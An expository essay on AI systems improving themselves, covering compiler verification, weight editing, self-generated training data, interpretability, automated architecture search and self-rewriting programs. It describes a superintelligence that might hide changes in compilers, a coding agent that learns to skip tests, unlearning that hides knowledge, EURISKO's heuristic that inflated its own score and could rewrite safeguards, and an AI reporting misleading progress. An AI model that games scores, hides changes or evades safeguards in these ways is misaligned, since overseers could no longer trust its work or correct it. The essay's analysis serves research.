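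If the files differ, someone may have tampered with the suspect compiler, although there can be innocent causes, such as a compiler that writes the date into its output. If they match, the suspect compiler contains only what its source code describes, so people can check it by inspecting that code. The independent compiler may be slow or have faults, as long as it compiles this source code correctly and does not contain the same hidden change.

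Developers already compare compilers to catch ordinary mistakes. Willison quotes a developer who used agents to translate 25,000 lines of a JavaScript compiler from C++ to Rust in two weeks, and required both versions to produce identical output. Matching output shows that the translation is faithful, but it can't reveal faults copied from the original.

Wheeler's method has the same weakness if one AI wrote both compilers. Agents have made it easy to write another compiler, but a superintelligence that wanted to hide a change could put it in every compiler it wrote. People could use a compiler from before the AI existed, if it could compile the language. If the AI had invented the language, no such compiler would exist, and people would have to write a compiler themselves or get one from a system they had separate reasons to trust.

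## Reading and changing trained weights

Suppose the slow coding agent's developers train its model to fix bugs faster, and the model starts to skip the project's tests. This behavior comes from many small changes to the weights acting together, so there is no single line to correct. If the fault were in the scaffold, a programmer could find the line that decides when to run the tests and fix it.

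A labelled record of what happened makes faults much easier to trace. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, built an agent whose weights stay frozen while it improves its written notes and the rules for using them. After a failure, a separate AI agent found the faulty part of this memory 64.8% of the time when it had a step-by-step record, but only 13.0% of the time when it had just the final outcome. Developers can record every number a neural network computes, but that record has no labels for what the numbers mean.

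The same weights also serve many behaviours, so changing them to fix one behaviour can damage others. A neuron in a language model computes one number, its activation, from the text so far. It multiplies a fixed list of numbers by this activation and adds the result to the stream of numbers passed from layer to layer. Together, a layer's neurons add *Wh*, where *h* is the list of their activations and each column of the matrix *W* is one neuron's fixed list.

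Suppose an engineer wants *Wh* to change by *d* on one faulty input. Adding *d*(*i*) × *h*(*j*)/(*h*·*h*) to the entry in row *i* and column *j* of *W* does exactly that. But on another input, with activations *g*, the output changes too, by

*d* × (*g*·*h*)/(*h*·*h*).

If *h* is (1, 0) and *g* is (0.6, 0.8), the second input gets 60% of the correction, whether it needs it or not.

To repair itself without such damage, a system would have to find the mechanism behind the skipped tests and everything else that depends on it. It could also train the model on more data, test it and keep whatever scores better, as developers mostly do now. That takes a good verifier and a lot of compute, but very little understanding of how the model works.

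### Editing one fact

The best-known attempt at a precise repair is ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) describe in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. To find where a model stores a fact such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, they ran the model on a sentence about the subject and recorded its activations. They then ran it again with noise added to the subject's name, which made the model answer wrongly, and restored the recorded activations one place at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. These were mostly in the middle layers, at the last token of the name.

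ROME changes a single matrix in one of those layers. It makes a correction like the one above, but uses statistics about typical text to change the matrix's outputs for common inputs as little as possible. After such an edit, a model can place the tower in Rome even when someone rewords the question.

Later studies found side effects. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) showed that edited models often fail to update facts that follow from the new one, such as which country the tower is in. *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) found that models edited many times in a row gradually lost earlier edits and other skills, then broke down abruptly. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that using this kind of tracing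 to locate a fact barely helps predict which layer is best to edit.

A likely reason is that models recall a fact by several paths. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. An edit to one layer may override those paths for one question but not for another.

### Changing a habit

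Other edits affect nearly everything a model writes. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics by editing its weights without any training. The small model was known to often repeat the same few lines while reasoning, and on 93% of the problems in a competition mathematics test it reached the token limit without giving an answer.

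Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructs the edit from the published logs:

1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a piece of productive reasoning and a version that went in circles.
2. It ran the model on all eight and averaged the stream of numbers separately for the two kinds. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction *u* in which the stream moves when the model loops.
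3. If *w* is a neuron's fixed list, *u*·*w* measures how strongly the neuron pushes towards looping. Astra replaced *w* with *w* − *α*(*u*·*w*)*u*. With *α* = 1, the push disappears. With *α* = 6, a push of *a* becomes −5*a*, so the neuron now pushes away from looping.
4. After several trials, Astra used *α* = 6 on 64 neurons in each of two layers.

This changed 0.016% of the weights and raised the score from 7.9% to 48.1%. The score on an instruction-following test roughly tripled, because looping had spoiled those answers too.

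The edit took less insight than it seems. Barry replaced Astra's eight-hour search for the right neurons and amounts with a standard optimisation method that took a few minutes, changed an eighth as many weights and worked about as well. A version that found the looping direction with a simple repetition detector and no language model still scored 47.8%. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) notes that the unedited model already scores 44–52% with its long reasoning mode switched off, which is the default. Astra's edits could only remove obstacles to abilities a model already had. On Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, they raised the mathematics score from 6.8% to 7.7% at best.

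Astra used code for that edit. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, considers reading weights without tools a separate and more interesting question. Astra looked at the 17,253 weights of a small network and correctly concluded that it played the video game Breakout. A model on Willison's laptop also recognised Breakout, Pong and Pac-Man from the weights, taking about an hour for each. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, warns that some of the other experiments rest on only three or four correct answers to toy problems.

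Astra could also write small game-playing networks from scratch, and they beat networks trained for 100 million steps. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) had Claude Fable 5.2 set all 5,994 weights of a network that recognises handwritten digits. Claude used the kind of hand-designed filters researchers relied on before deep learning. Writing weights directly works when the writer can figure out what each part of the network should compute. People train networks largely because they can't do that for most tasks.

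A cruder method changes the weights without analyzing neurons. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 on toxic text. They subtracted the original weights from the copy's weights to isolate the change, then subtracted that change from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little loss of general ability. Adding such a change instead gives a model a skill that another copy has learned, provided both started from the same weights.

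For the coding agent, developers could train a copy to skip tests, then subtract the resulting change in weights from the original. But a behaviour can become less common while its cause remains. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

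### SEAL and the problem of forgetting

Fine-tuning can teach a model much more than one fact or habit, but someone has to supply the data. In SEAL, which Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) describe in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, the model writes its own. To learn the contents of a passage, it goes through this loop:

1. The model reads the passage and writes several "self-edits", which here are mostly lists of facts that follow from it.
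2. SEAL fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each self-edit.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. SEAL trains the original model to write more self-edits like the ones that led to the best scores.
5. The loop starts again with the improved model.

Fine-tuning the model on the passages alone gave 33.5% correct answers. Adding its own self-edits raised this to 39.7% before it had practiced writing them, and to 47.0% after two rounds of the loop. Using text from GPT-4.1, a far stronger model, gave slightly less than 47.0%. On a simplified set of visual puzzles, where the model chose how to vary the examples and which training settings to use, practice raised its success rate from 20% to 72.5%.

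The rise from 39.7% to 47.0% is recursive in Dong and colleagues' sense, because the model writes better lessons after practice than it did before. But people still decide most of the process in advance. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any code that changes the system, but SEAL restricts it to training data and settings, which a fixed procedure turns into new weights. The loop also needs questions with known answers, and testing each self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds even with a small model.

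SEAL's main weakness is forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues had the model learn one passage after another, its scores on earlier passages gradually fell. Each round of fine-tuning changes weights that also encode what the model learned before, and training on only the new data doesn't penalise the loss of old knowledge. Mixing old passages in with the new ones reduces the forgetting, but every update then takes more compute.

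Retraining from scratch avoids this build-up of patches. It can also exclude unwanted material from the start, which keeps knowledge out of a model more reliably than trying to erase it later. But retraining takes weeks or months of computing, and the new model may have faults that the old one did not, or may not keep the old one's goals.

### When a model learns from its own output

A system that wrote all its successors' training data could degrade them. Suppose 1% of a coding agent's fixes use a rare but valuable technique, and its successor trains on 100 of these fixes. The chance that none of them uses the technique is 0.99^100, or about 37%. In that case, the successor can't learn the technique from them, and neither can any later model that trains only on its predecessor's output. If each model exactly copies the proportions in its sample and generates 100 new fixes for the next, the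 technique has a 99% chance of eventually dying out. In the other 1% of cases, every fix eventually uses it.

Training a model on text generated by earlier models can degrade it, which researchers call model collapse. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned successive generations of a small language model, each on text generated by the one before. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Keeping 10% of the original training data made the decline much smaller.

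Keeping all the earlier data works better still. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) analysed a simple model that fits a straight line to noisy data. If each generation's data replaces the previous data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If each generation's data is added to all the earlier data, the new errors in generation *i* affect a shrinking share of the dataset and add only about 1/*i*² of the starting error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the total error stays below about 1.64 times its starting value.

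An outside check can make self-generated data useful rather than risky. If a coding agent tries to fix a hard bug 100 times and one fix passes a good test suite, training on that fix teaches its successor to solve such bugs more reliably. SEAL's questions serve as the same kind of check. The check has to be sound, or the successor will learn to produce flawed solutions that pass it. The data also has to stay varied, because a filter that keeps only the most common correct solution would still make the rare technique disappear.

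### How much of a network people can read

None of this training requires anyone to know how the network works, but precise repairs do. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes the most ambitious hope for making such repairs, which is to read a network the way people read a program. For years, this seemed impossible because a single neuron could respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and many researchers instead trained a second model to separate the concepts.

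Opinion began to shift in 2026. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues' *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that explanations of a model's behaviour can be as compact with plain neurons as with those second models. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that most neurons have one main function. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and estimates that in one open language model about 90% of these halves have one main function, 7% have two related functions and 2–4% remain unexplained. Some odd combinations of functions make sense in light of how they developed. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

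Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Anthropic's November work, which looked at what neurons add to the stream as well as what activates them, supports part of it. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that responds to both a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The contexts are unrelated, but in both the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

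A network of readable neurons can still be too large to follow. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, kept about the strongest 8% of the activations in the main part of one model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. At fifteen words per neuron, explaining how the largest model chose a single token would take more than four million words.

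The connections between components can also mislead anyone who reads the weights. Turner and colleagues point out that two components can be strongly connected even if they never act together, so a reader may see a mechanism that the model never uses.

Two leading research teams have lowered their aims. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that Google DeepMind's team turned from complete reverse-engineering to more immediate problems in 2025. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3 that Anthropic's team now concentrates on safety work that could prove useful within 18 months, after a full account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. The team is hurrying partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could. It has made more progress with tools that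 translate a model's internal activity into text, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

### Would a superintelligence understand itself?

Interpretability is an intellectual task, so a superintelligence would probably understand its own weights better than human researchers could. This does not mean it would understand them completely, or just because they were its own.

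A system doesn't automatically understand the processes it runs. People recognise faces without knowing how they do it, and present AI models have the same limitation. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Models do have some access to their own states, however. In an October 2025 experiment listed on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, researchers inserted the activity pattern for a concept into a model and asked whether it noticed anything. The best model detected and named the concept about a fifth of the time.

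A superintelligence wouldn't have to rely on introspection, because it could study a copy of itself as an outside object. If it were built like today's models, it couldn't take in the whole copy at once. At one token per weight, DeepSeek-V4's 1.6 trillion weights would fill a million-token context window 1.6 million times. But it could study the copy piece by piece, as programmers do with large programs, and logic doesn't prevent a system from storing a full description of itself on disk. Unlike a brain scientist, it could run the copy twice on exactly the same input, switch off one neuron the second time, and record every number that changed.

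More intelligence would help least where the weights have no pattern. A network that has memorised millions of separate facts may have no explanation much shorter than the list of those facts. Even a complete description would not let the system predict everything the copy would do, for the same reason that no program can decide how every other program behaves.

Even partial understanding could make training far more precise. Shone and Dunlap found that comparing a model's neurons before and after fine-tuning helps an auditor discover hidden behaviours. A superintelligence might use this comparison to find what made the coding agent skip its tests, write training data to correct that habit, and check which other neurons the retraining changed. If it couldn't interpret its own network this way, it could try to design a successor that was easier to interpret.

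## Designing new architectures and learning algorithms

A successor that is easier to interpret, or that takes less compute to train, may need a different architecture or learning algorithm. Researchers have been automating parts of this design work for about a decade. Every automated search needs a space of possible designs, a way to propose candidates from that space, and a way to estimate each candidate's quality using far less compute than training it at full size.

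### 800 chips against random guesses

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) searched for a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. Each design specified the height, width and number of filters in every layer, where a filter is a small grid of weights that slides over the image. With four options for each, there are 64 kinds of layer and 64^15, or about 10^27, networks with 15 layers, not counting the optional connections between layers.

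A small neural network, the controller, wrote out designs one choice at a time. The system trained a network of each design and turned its accuracy on 5,000 unseen images into a reward *R*. It then adjusted the controller's weights in proportion to

(*R* − *b*) × ∇ log *P*,

where *P* is the probability that the controller had given to that design, ∇ log *P* is the change in the controller's weights that raises this probability fastest, and *b* is a running average of past results. Designs that beat the average became more likely, and the others less likely.

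The search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) gives its duration as two weeks, while the survey *AutoML* (2019) gives 28 days, so it used between about 270,000 and 540,000 GPU-hours. The best network misclassified 3.65% of the test images, compared with 3.74% for the best human-designed network of a similar kind.

Clever methods for proposing designs turned out to matter less than this effort suggested. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) picked designs at random and stopped training the unpromising ones early. On two standard benchmarks, this did at least as well as ENAS, a leading search method. According to *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019), even a single random design can perform well if people have carefully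 chosen the set of possible designs, and many papers in the field never compared their results with random designs. Much of the credit for the early results therefore belongs to the people who decided which designs the search could consider.

### Evolving the learning rule

*AutoML-Zero* (2020) removed most of that human help. The search started from empty programs, edited them at random and kept copying the best performers. It found neural networks that learn by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. It also found other familiar techniques where they suited the task, such as shrinking these adjustments over time, but the tasks were all tiny.

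*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar search that found a better optimiser, the rule for changing each weight at every training step. The usual optimiser, AdamW, tracks two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient (how steeply the loss rises as the weight increases) and one of the gradient's square.

Random guessing failed here. Chen and colleagues tried more than two million random programs on a cheap task, and all of them did much worse than AdamW. So they started from AdamW and let it evolve. The system picked two programs from a population of a thousand, copied the better one, altered a line of the copy and discarded the oldest program. After about 3,000 days of chip time, and some simplification by the researchers, this produced Lion:

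- change = sign(0.9*m* + 0.1*g*)
- new *m* = 0.99*m* + 0.01*g*

Here *g* is the latest gradient and *m* is a running average of earlier ones. If *m* is 0.5 and *g* is −2, the sum is 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25. This is positive, so Lion lowers the weight by one step, and it would take the same step if the sum were 25. Like AdamW, it also shrinks every weight slightly. Lion needs less memory than AdamW because it stores only one average per weight. It cut the compute for training some image models by up to a factor of five, but on some large language datasets its advantage over AdamW was not statistically significant.

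The searches also found tricks that worked only on small tasks. Each test took at most 20 minutes on one chip, while the real training jobs could be more than 10,000 times larger. At some point in a search, the programs kept improving on the small task but got worse on one about 500 times larger. This happened early in half of 50 searches. Chen and colleagues therefore tested promising programs on a series of larger tasks before choosing one.

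Lion is short enough for people to read. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, counts this as an advantage over rules that take the form of a large neural network. Such learned rules have usually failed to carry over from small training tasks to large models. Results in reinforcement learning have been more encouraging. Google DeepMind's DiscoRL (2025) used the experience of many agents in many environments to train a network that determines how agents update themselves. The resulting rule beat the best human-designed ones on a standard set of Atari games and did well on games that were not used to develop it.

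Giving a search more freedom produces more broken programs. In *OPTScientist* (2026), AI agents write optimisers in a special language that rules out many malformed programs but still allows unfamiliar combinations of mechanisms.

### Language models as designers

Language models can write any change as ordinary code, so people no longer have to list the options in advance. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that used this approach to look for new kinds of linear attention. Linear attention compresses the records of earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory, which is faster for long texts but can lose details.

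ASI-Arch repeats three steps:

1. A language model reads notes from earlier experiments and relevant findings from about 100 papers, then proposes a new design and writes the code.
2. The system trains a small version with 20 million weights. If the code crashes, a model repairs it.
3. Another model compares the result with those of related designs and writes down the lessons for the next round.

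In 1,773 experiments, the system found 1,350 designs that beat DeltaNet, an existing form of linear attention. Xu and colleagues tested about 150 with 340 million weights, and counted 105 as better than any previous design. They then trained the top five with 1.3 billion weights. On average, the best scored 0.97 percentage points higher than DeltaNet, while Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison, beat DeltaNet by 0.34 points.

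The first version of the paper was called *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* and presented the system as artificial superintelligence for AI research. That was a wild exaggeration, since ASI-Arch mostly ran on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and the revised paper is more modest. Its own numbers also give reasons for caution:

- On six benchmarks that had played no part in the search, the five finalists beat DeltaNet by only 0.29 points on average.
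- Gated DeltaNet, which people designed as an improvement on DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points *lower* than DeltaNet in the same comparison. Gaps of this size may not mean much.
- The finalists trained 18–32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42–99% more memory. In the same time, DeltaNet could have learned from 21–48% more text.
- A third of each design's score during the search came from a language model's opinion of qualities such as elegance and novelty, so a persuasive description could have helped a mediocre design.

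Few of the ideas were new. A language model traced 52% of the components to the human literature and 38% to ASI-Arch's own experiments, and judged 10% original. In the best 105 designs, it judged only 6.6% of the components original. When the system applied some of the lessons to three other families of architecture, all three improved, one by 2.05 points. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) extends the approach to training data and training algorithms.

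A newer system needed far fewer experiments. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) set up a team of 16 GPT-6 Astra agents and gave each a background in a different field, such as adaptive filtering or dynamical systems. The agents kept private notes and shared their results. The team could make only 80 proposals, so a formula decided whose turn it was, favouring agents with recent successes while also giving turns to those that had made few proposals.

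The winning design adds a second memory to an existing architecture called GDN2. The second memory stores information useful for every query, while the original one stores answers to particular queries. One agent suggested the addition and two others refined it. A later version updated the original memory first, which improved text prediction but hurt retrieval. In response, another agent reversed the order, so that the original memory only had to correct the second memory's errors.

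With 150 million weights and the same training compute, the new design answered 29.8% of retrieval questions correctly, compared with 25.8% for GDN2. With 1.3 billion weights, it beat GDN2 in every category. The team also did better than versions of itself that lacked the varied backgrounds, the private notes or the formula, though Liu and colleagues appear to have run each version only once.

The results of a search also depend on what it rewards. When the agents had to improve only text prediction, their best design did worse on common-sense questions and retrieval than the one from the main search. Karpathy's agent, which sped up the training of a small language model by trial and error, had this kind of narrow goal.

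Agents have had less success at choosing training data. In *PARETORSI-GYM* (2026), Wang, Wu and colleagues had them pick data in five rounds to improve small models in mathematics, code, finance, medicine and science. The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5, raised scores by 2.3 points on average when the researchers used the checkpoint with the highest practice-test score. But by the final round, mathematics scores had fallen on all three models it trained. In seven of nine set-ups, practice scores peaked before the final round.

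### When the small winner loses

The team's design kept its lead over GDN2 at the larger size, but its advantage in retrieval shrank from 4.0 points to 0.4, while on common-sense questions it went from 0.3 points behind to 1.9 ahead. Today's largest models have about a thousand times as many weights as the larger of the two test models, so these gaps could change again at that scale.

This is the main difficulty in automating architecture design. A search can afford thousands of small tests, but the design that wins them may not be the best one at full size. Suppose that the losses of two designs depend on training compute *C* as follows, with *C* = 1 for a small test:

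- Design A: 2 + 2 × *C*^(−0.10)
- Design B: 2 + 2.4 × *C*^(−0.12)

The 2 at the start is the loss that even the best possible model would have, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Design B starts out worse but improves faster.

| Compute | Loss of A | Loss of B | Compute A needs to match B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.40 | 0.16 times as much |
| 100 | 3.26 | 3.38 | 0.41 times as much |
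| 10,000 | 2.80 | 2.79 | About the same |
| 1,000,000 | 2.50 | 2.46 | 2.6 times as much |
| 100,000,000 | 2.32 | 2.26 | 6.4 times as much |

A search that relied on small tests would choose A, even if each test were a hundred times larger. At full size, A would waste most of its compute. The bottom row is realistic. DeepSeek-V4 took about 80 million times as much compute to train as one of ASI-Arch's small models, by an estimate that multiplies the number of weights used per token by the number of tokens.

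Researchers can test each design at several sizes and extend the curves, but small errors in the measured exponents can greatly change where they expect the curves to cross. The curves cross where *C*^0.02 = 1.2, at a compute of about 9,100. If the researchers measured the difference between the exponents as 0.015 instead of 0.02, they would expect the crossing at 190,000. With 0.025, they would expect it at about 1,500.

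Something similar seems to have happened with the Transformer, the attention-based architecture used in nearly all current language models. It replaced the LSTM, which reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained both at a range of small sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The Transformer was ahead throughout these tests, but its advantage grew as the models improved. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm could even do worse at small scale and still be better at large scale. Researchers who relied on small tests would then reject it.

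Many other improvements are much easier to test because a small experiment can reveal them. Gundlach and colleagues found that several later refinements to the Transformer, and the switch to the optimiser Adam, on which AdamW is based, saved about the same proportion of compute at every size they tried. Most of these improvements saved less than half the compute, and their gains overlapped. If the separate gains from all the measured changes, including the switch from LSTMs, had multiplied, they would have reduced compute by a factor of 21.7, but together the changes reduced it by a factor of only 7.9.

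### What past progress was worth

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. At this pace, the 11% saving that Karpathy's agent found would equal about six weeks of progress.

Measuring progress at one fixed level is a poor guide to how much the same ideas save in a much larger training run. An earlier, widely cited estimate put the gain in training efficiency from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reconstruct this gain from individual innovations and could account for about 3,360-fold at 2023 compute levels. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this came from two changes whose benefits grew with compute. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers improved efficiency 352-fold, and a better way of dividing compute between larger models and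 more text improved it another 3.7-fold. With very little compute, all the innovations they could account for might have improved efficiency only about 20-fold.

These large figures are extrapolations. The biggest model in the experiments had 29 million weights, and a small error in the estimate of how quickly LSTMs improve would change the result considerably. Data and other innovations that the experiments left out may explain some of the remaining gap. The basic finding is still plausible, and it means part of what looks like a steady stream of new ideas came from using more compute on a few old ones.

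It also makes the measured speed of progress depend on which design is used as the baseline. If developers keep training the same type of Transformer with more compute each year, its efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but its advantage over a simpler Transformer stays at a factor of two. An AI could therefore report rapid improvement over an old design without having found anything better than the current one.

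If the largest gains depend on scale, a shortage of compute would slow both their discovery and their use. A superintelligence might work out a theory for predicting which designs will scale well, and would then need fewer large experiments. No current theory is reliable enough for this.

### Can AI choose the right experiment?

Choosing what to test at scale takes research taste. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) define this as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Their benchmark measures the last two. In each of eight AI research tasks, the model or person being tested only describes experiments, and a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, carries them out. This separates taste from coding skill. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computation on one chip.

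Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. If a model needs 20 hours to match a result that took the expert 40, it scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Leading models' scores had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

This is strong evidence that current models can choose experiments well when the goal is clear. But the quality of their final results, regardless of how much of the 40 hours a model used, doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Claude Fable 5.1 also rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was due to chance, whereas the best people first measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any gains smaller than that.

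A language model classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a structural component that was new to the literature. None of the human submissions had one either. About 72% of the human submissions combined published components and 20% tuned a known method, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little to produce a new idea.

Real research also rarely comes with a ready-made score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant. The human standard also still came from people who had seen the scoring method.

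TasteVal gives the model its research problem, so it doesn't test one of the hardest parts of taste, which is choosing the problem. In *rTaste* (2026), agents start from a paper and choose what to test. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests whether models can identify which of two proposals for AI safety experiments experienced researchers preferred. Other researchers agree with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time, and models do worse. The benchmark measures agreement with experts, not whether the preferred experiment would have worked.

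Anthropic has also compared Claude's judgement with its researchers'. It took 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had gone off course, showed Claude only what had happened up to that point, and asked for the next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whose step was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview won 64%.

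These moments favour Claude, because Anthropic picked ones where the human's choice had gone badly. In 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If both rates held in general, Claude would beat the researcher on most decisions only if the researcher chose badly in more than two-thirds of them. The models might still help spot projects that have gone wrong, but they would also need to avoid changing good plans.

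In another experiment, Claude agents chose their own series of experiments on how to train a strong model using a weaker model as its supervisor. Anthropic measured how much of the gap each approach closed between the supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute.

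People had still picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents worked far more hours than two people could in a week. More importantly, although the agents were excellent at improving a score in small experiments, the winning method did not transfer cleanly to the larger models that Anthropic uses in its products. The searches for optimisers and architectures ran into the same difficulty.

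Anthropic argues that great taste may not be necessary, because most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, since one change of architecture, the switch to the Transformer, accounts for 72% of the gains they reconstructed, again on a logarithmic scale. But researchers had already added attention to recurrent networks such as LSTMs before the Transformer's inventors showed that a model could do without the recurrent part. An AI that mostly recombines known components might therefore find something equally important, provided it could tell which combination was worth testing at large scale.

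A system that could predict the results of experiments would not have to run them all. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the highest accuracy that random variation would allow. If the trend continued, models would close 90% of the gap by about October 2030. A superintelligence would presumably do better, but when it was unsure how a full-size model would perform, it would have to train one to find out.

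## Agents that rewrite their own program

In most experiments where an AI system changes itself, it rewrites its scaffold and leaves its weights unchanged, because rewriting a scaffold is far faster than testing a new architecture. The hard part is deciding which rewrites to keep. A system can keep a rewrite because it has proved that the change helps, because the new version scores better on a test, or because it judges the new code to be good.

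### EURISKO

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat ran one of the first such experiments around 1980. His earlier program AM had explored mathematics with a fixed set of heuristics, or rules of thumb, and eventually ran out of interesting discoveries. In its successor, EURISKO, heuristics could also edit heuristics. The program stored each heuristic as a record of its conditions, its actions and its worth, a number up to 1,000. One heuristic could take any rule, including itself, that was usually useless but occasionally very valuable, and propose narrower versions of it.

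EURISKO helped Lenat win a national tournament of the space-battle game Traveller in 1981, and again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat sorted through its ideas by hand and gave himself about 60% of the credit.

In Lenat's program EURISKO, a heuristic gained worth when it contributed to a valuable discovery. One new heuristic soon reached a worth of 999 by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic made a valuable discovery. Lenat could not at first see why it scored so high. The trick was difficult to block because the heuristics could change EURISKO's code, including any safeguard written there. Lenat finally added a small part of the program that the heuristics could not modify.

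### The Gödel machine

A system that demanded a proof of improvement would not fall for a rule like that, provided it had a correct definition of improvement. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed such a system on paper. It works like this:

1. The designer writes an initial program with two parts, a problem solver and a proof searcher, and a utility function *u*, such as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.
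2. The designer adds axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, the cost of each computation and whatever is known about the environment.
3. While the solver works, the searcher generates pairs, each made up of a possible rewrite and a proof.
4. It looks for a proof that *u*(run the rewrite now) > *u*(keep the present program and go on searching).
5. When it finds one, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

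Schmidhuber proved that, if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine accepts is optimal in the sense that running it now is better than waiting for any other rewrite the searcher might find later. This follows because the right-hand side of the inequality already includes the value of everything the search would go on to find. Suppose the present program would earn 100 units of reward if it never changed. Rewrite A would raise this to 110 but delete the proof searcher. If the machine waits, it will find rewrite B, which brings the total to 125 even after the delay. Keeping the present program is then worth 125, so the inequality for A is false and the machine waits for B.

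The result holds only relative to the axioms and the utility function. Axioms can be consistent but false, so a machine that reasons from a false description of its environment could prove that a harmful rewrite is an improvement.

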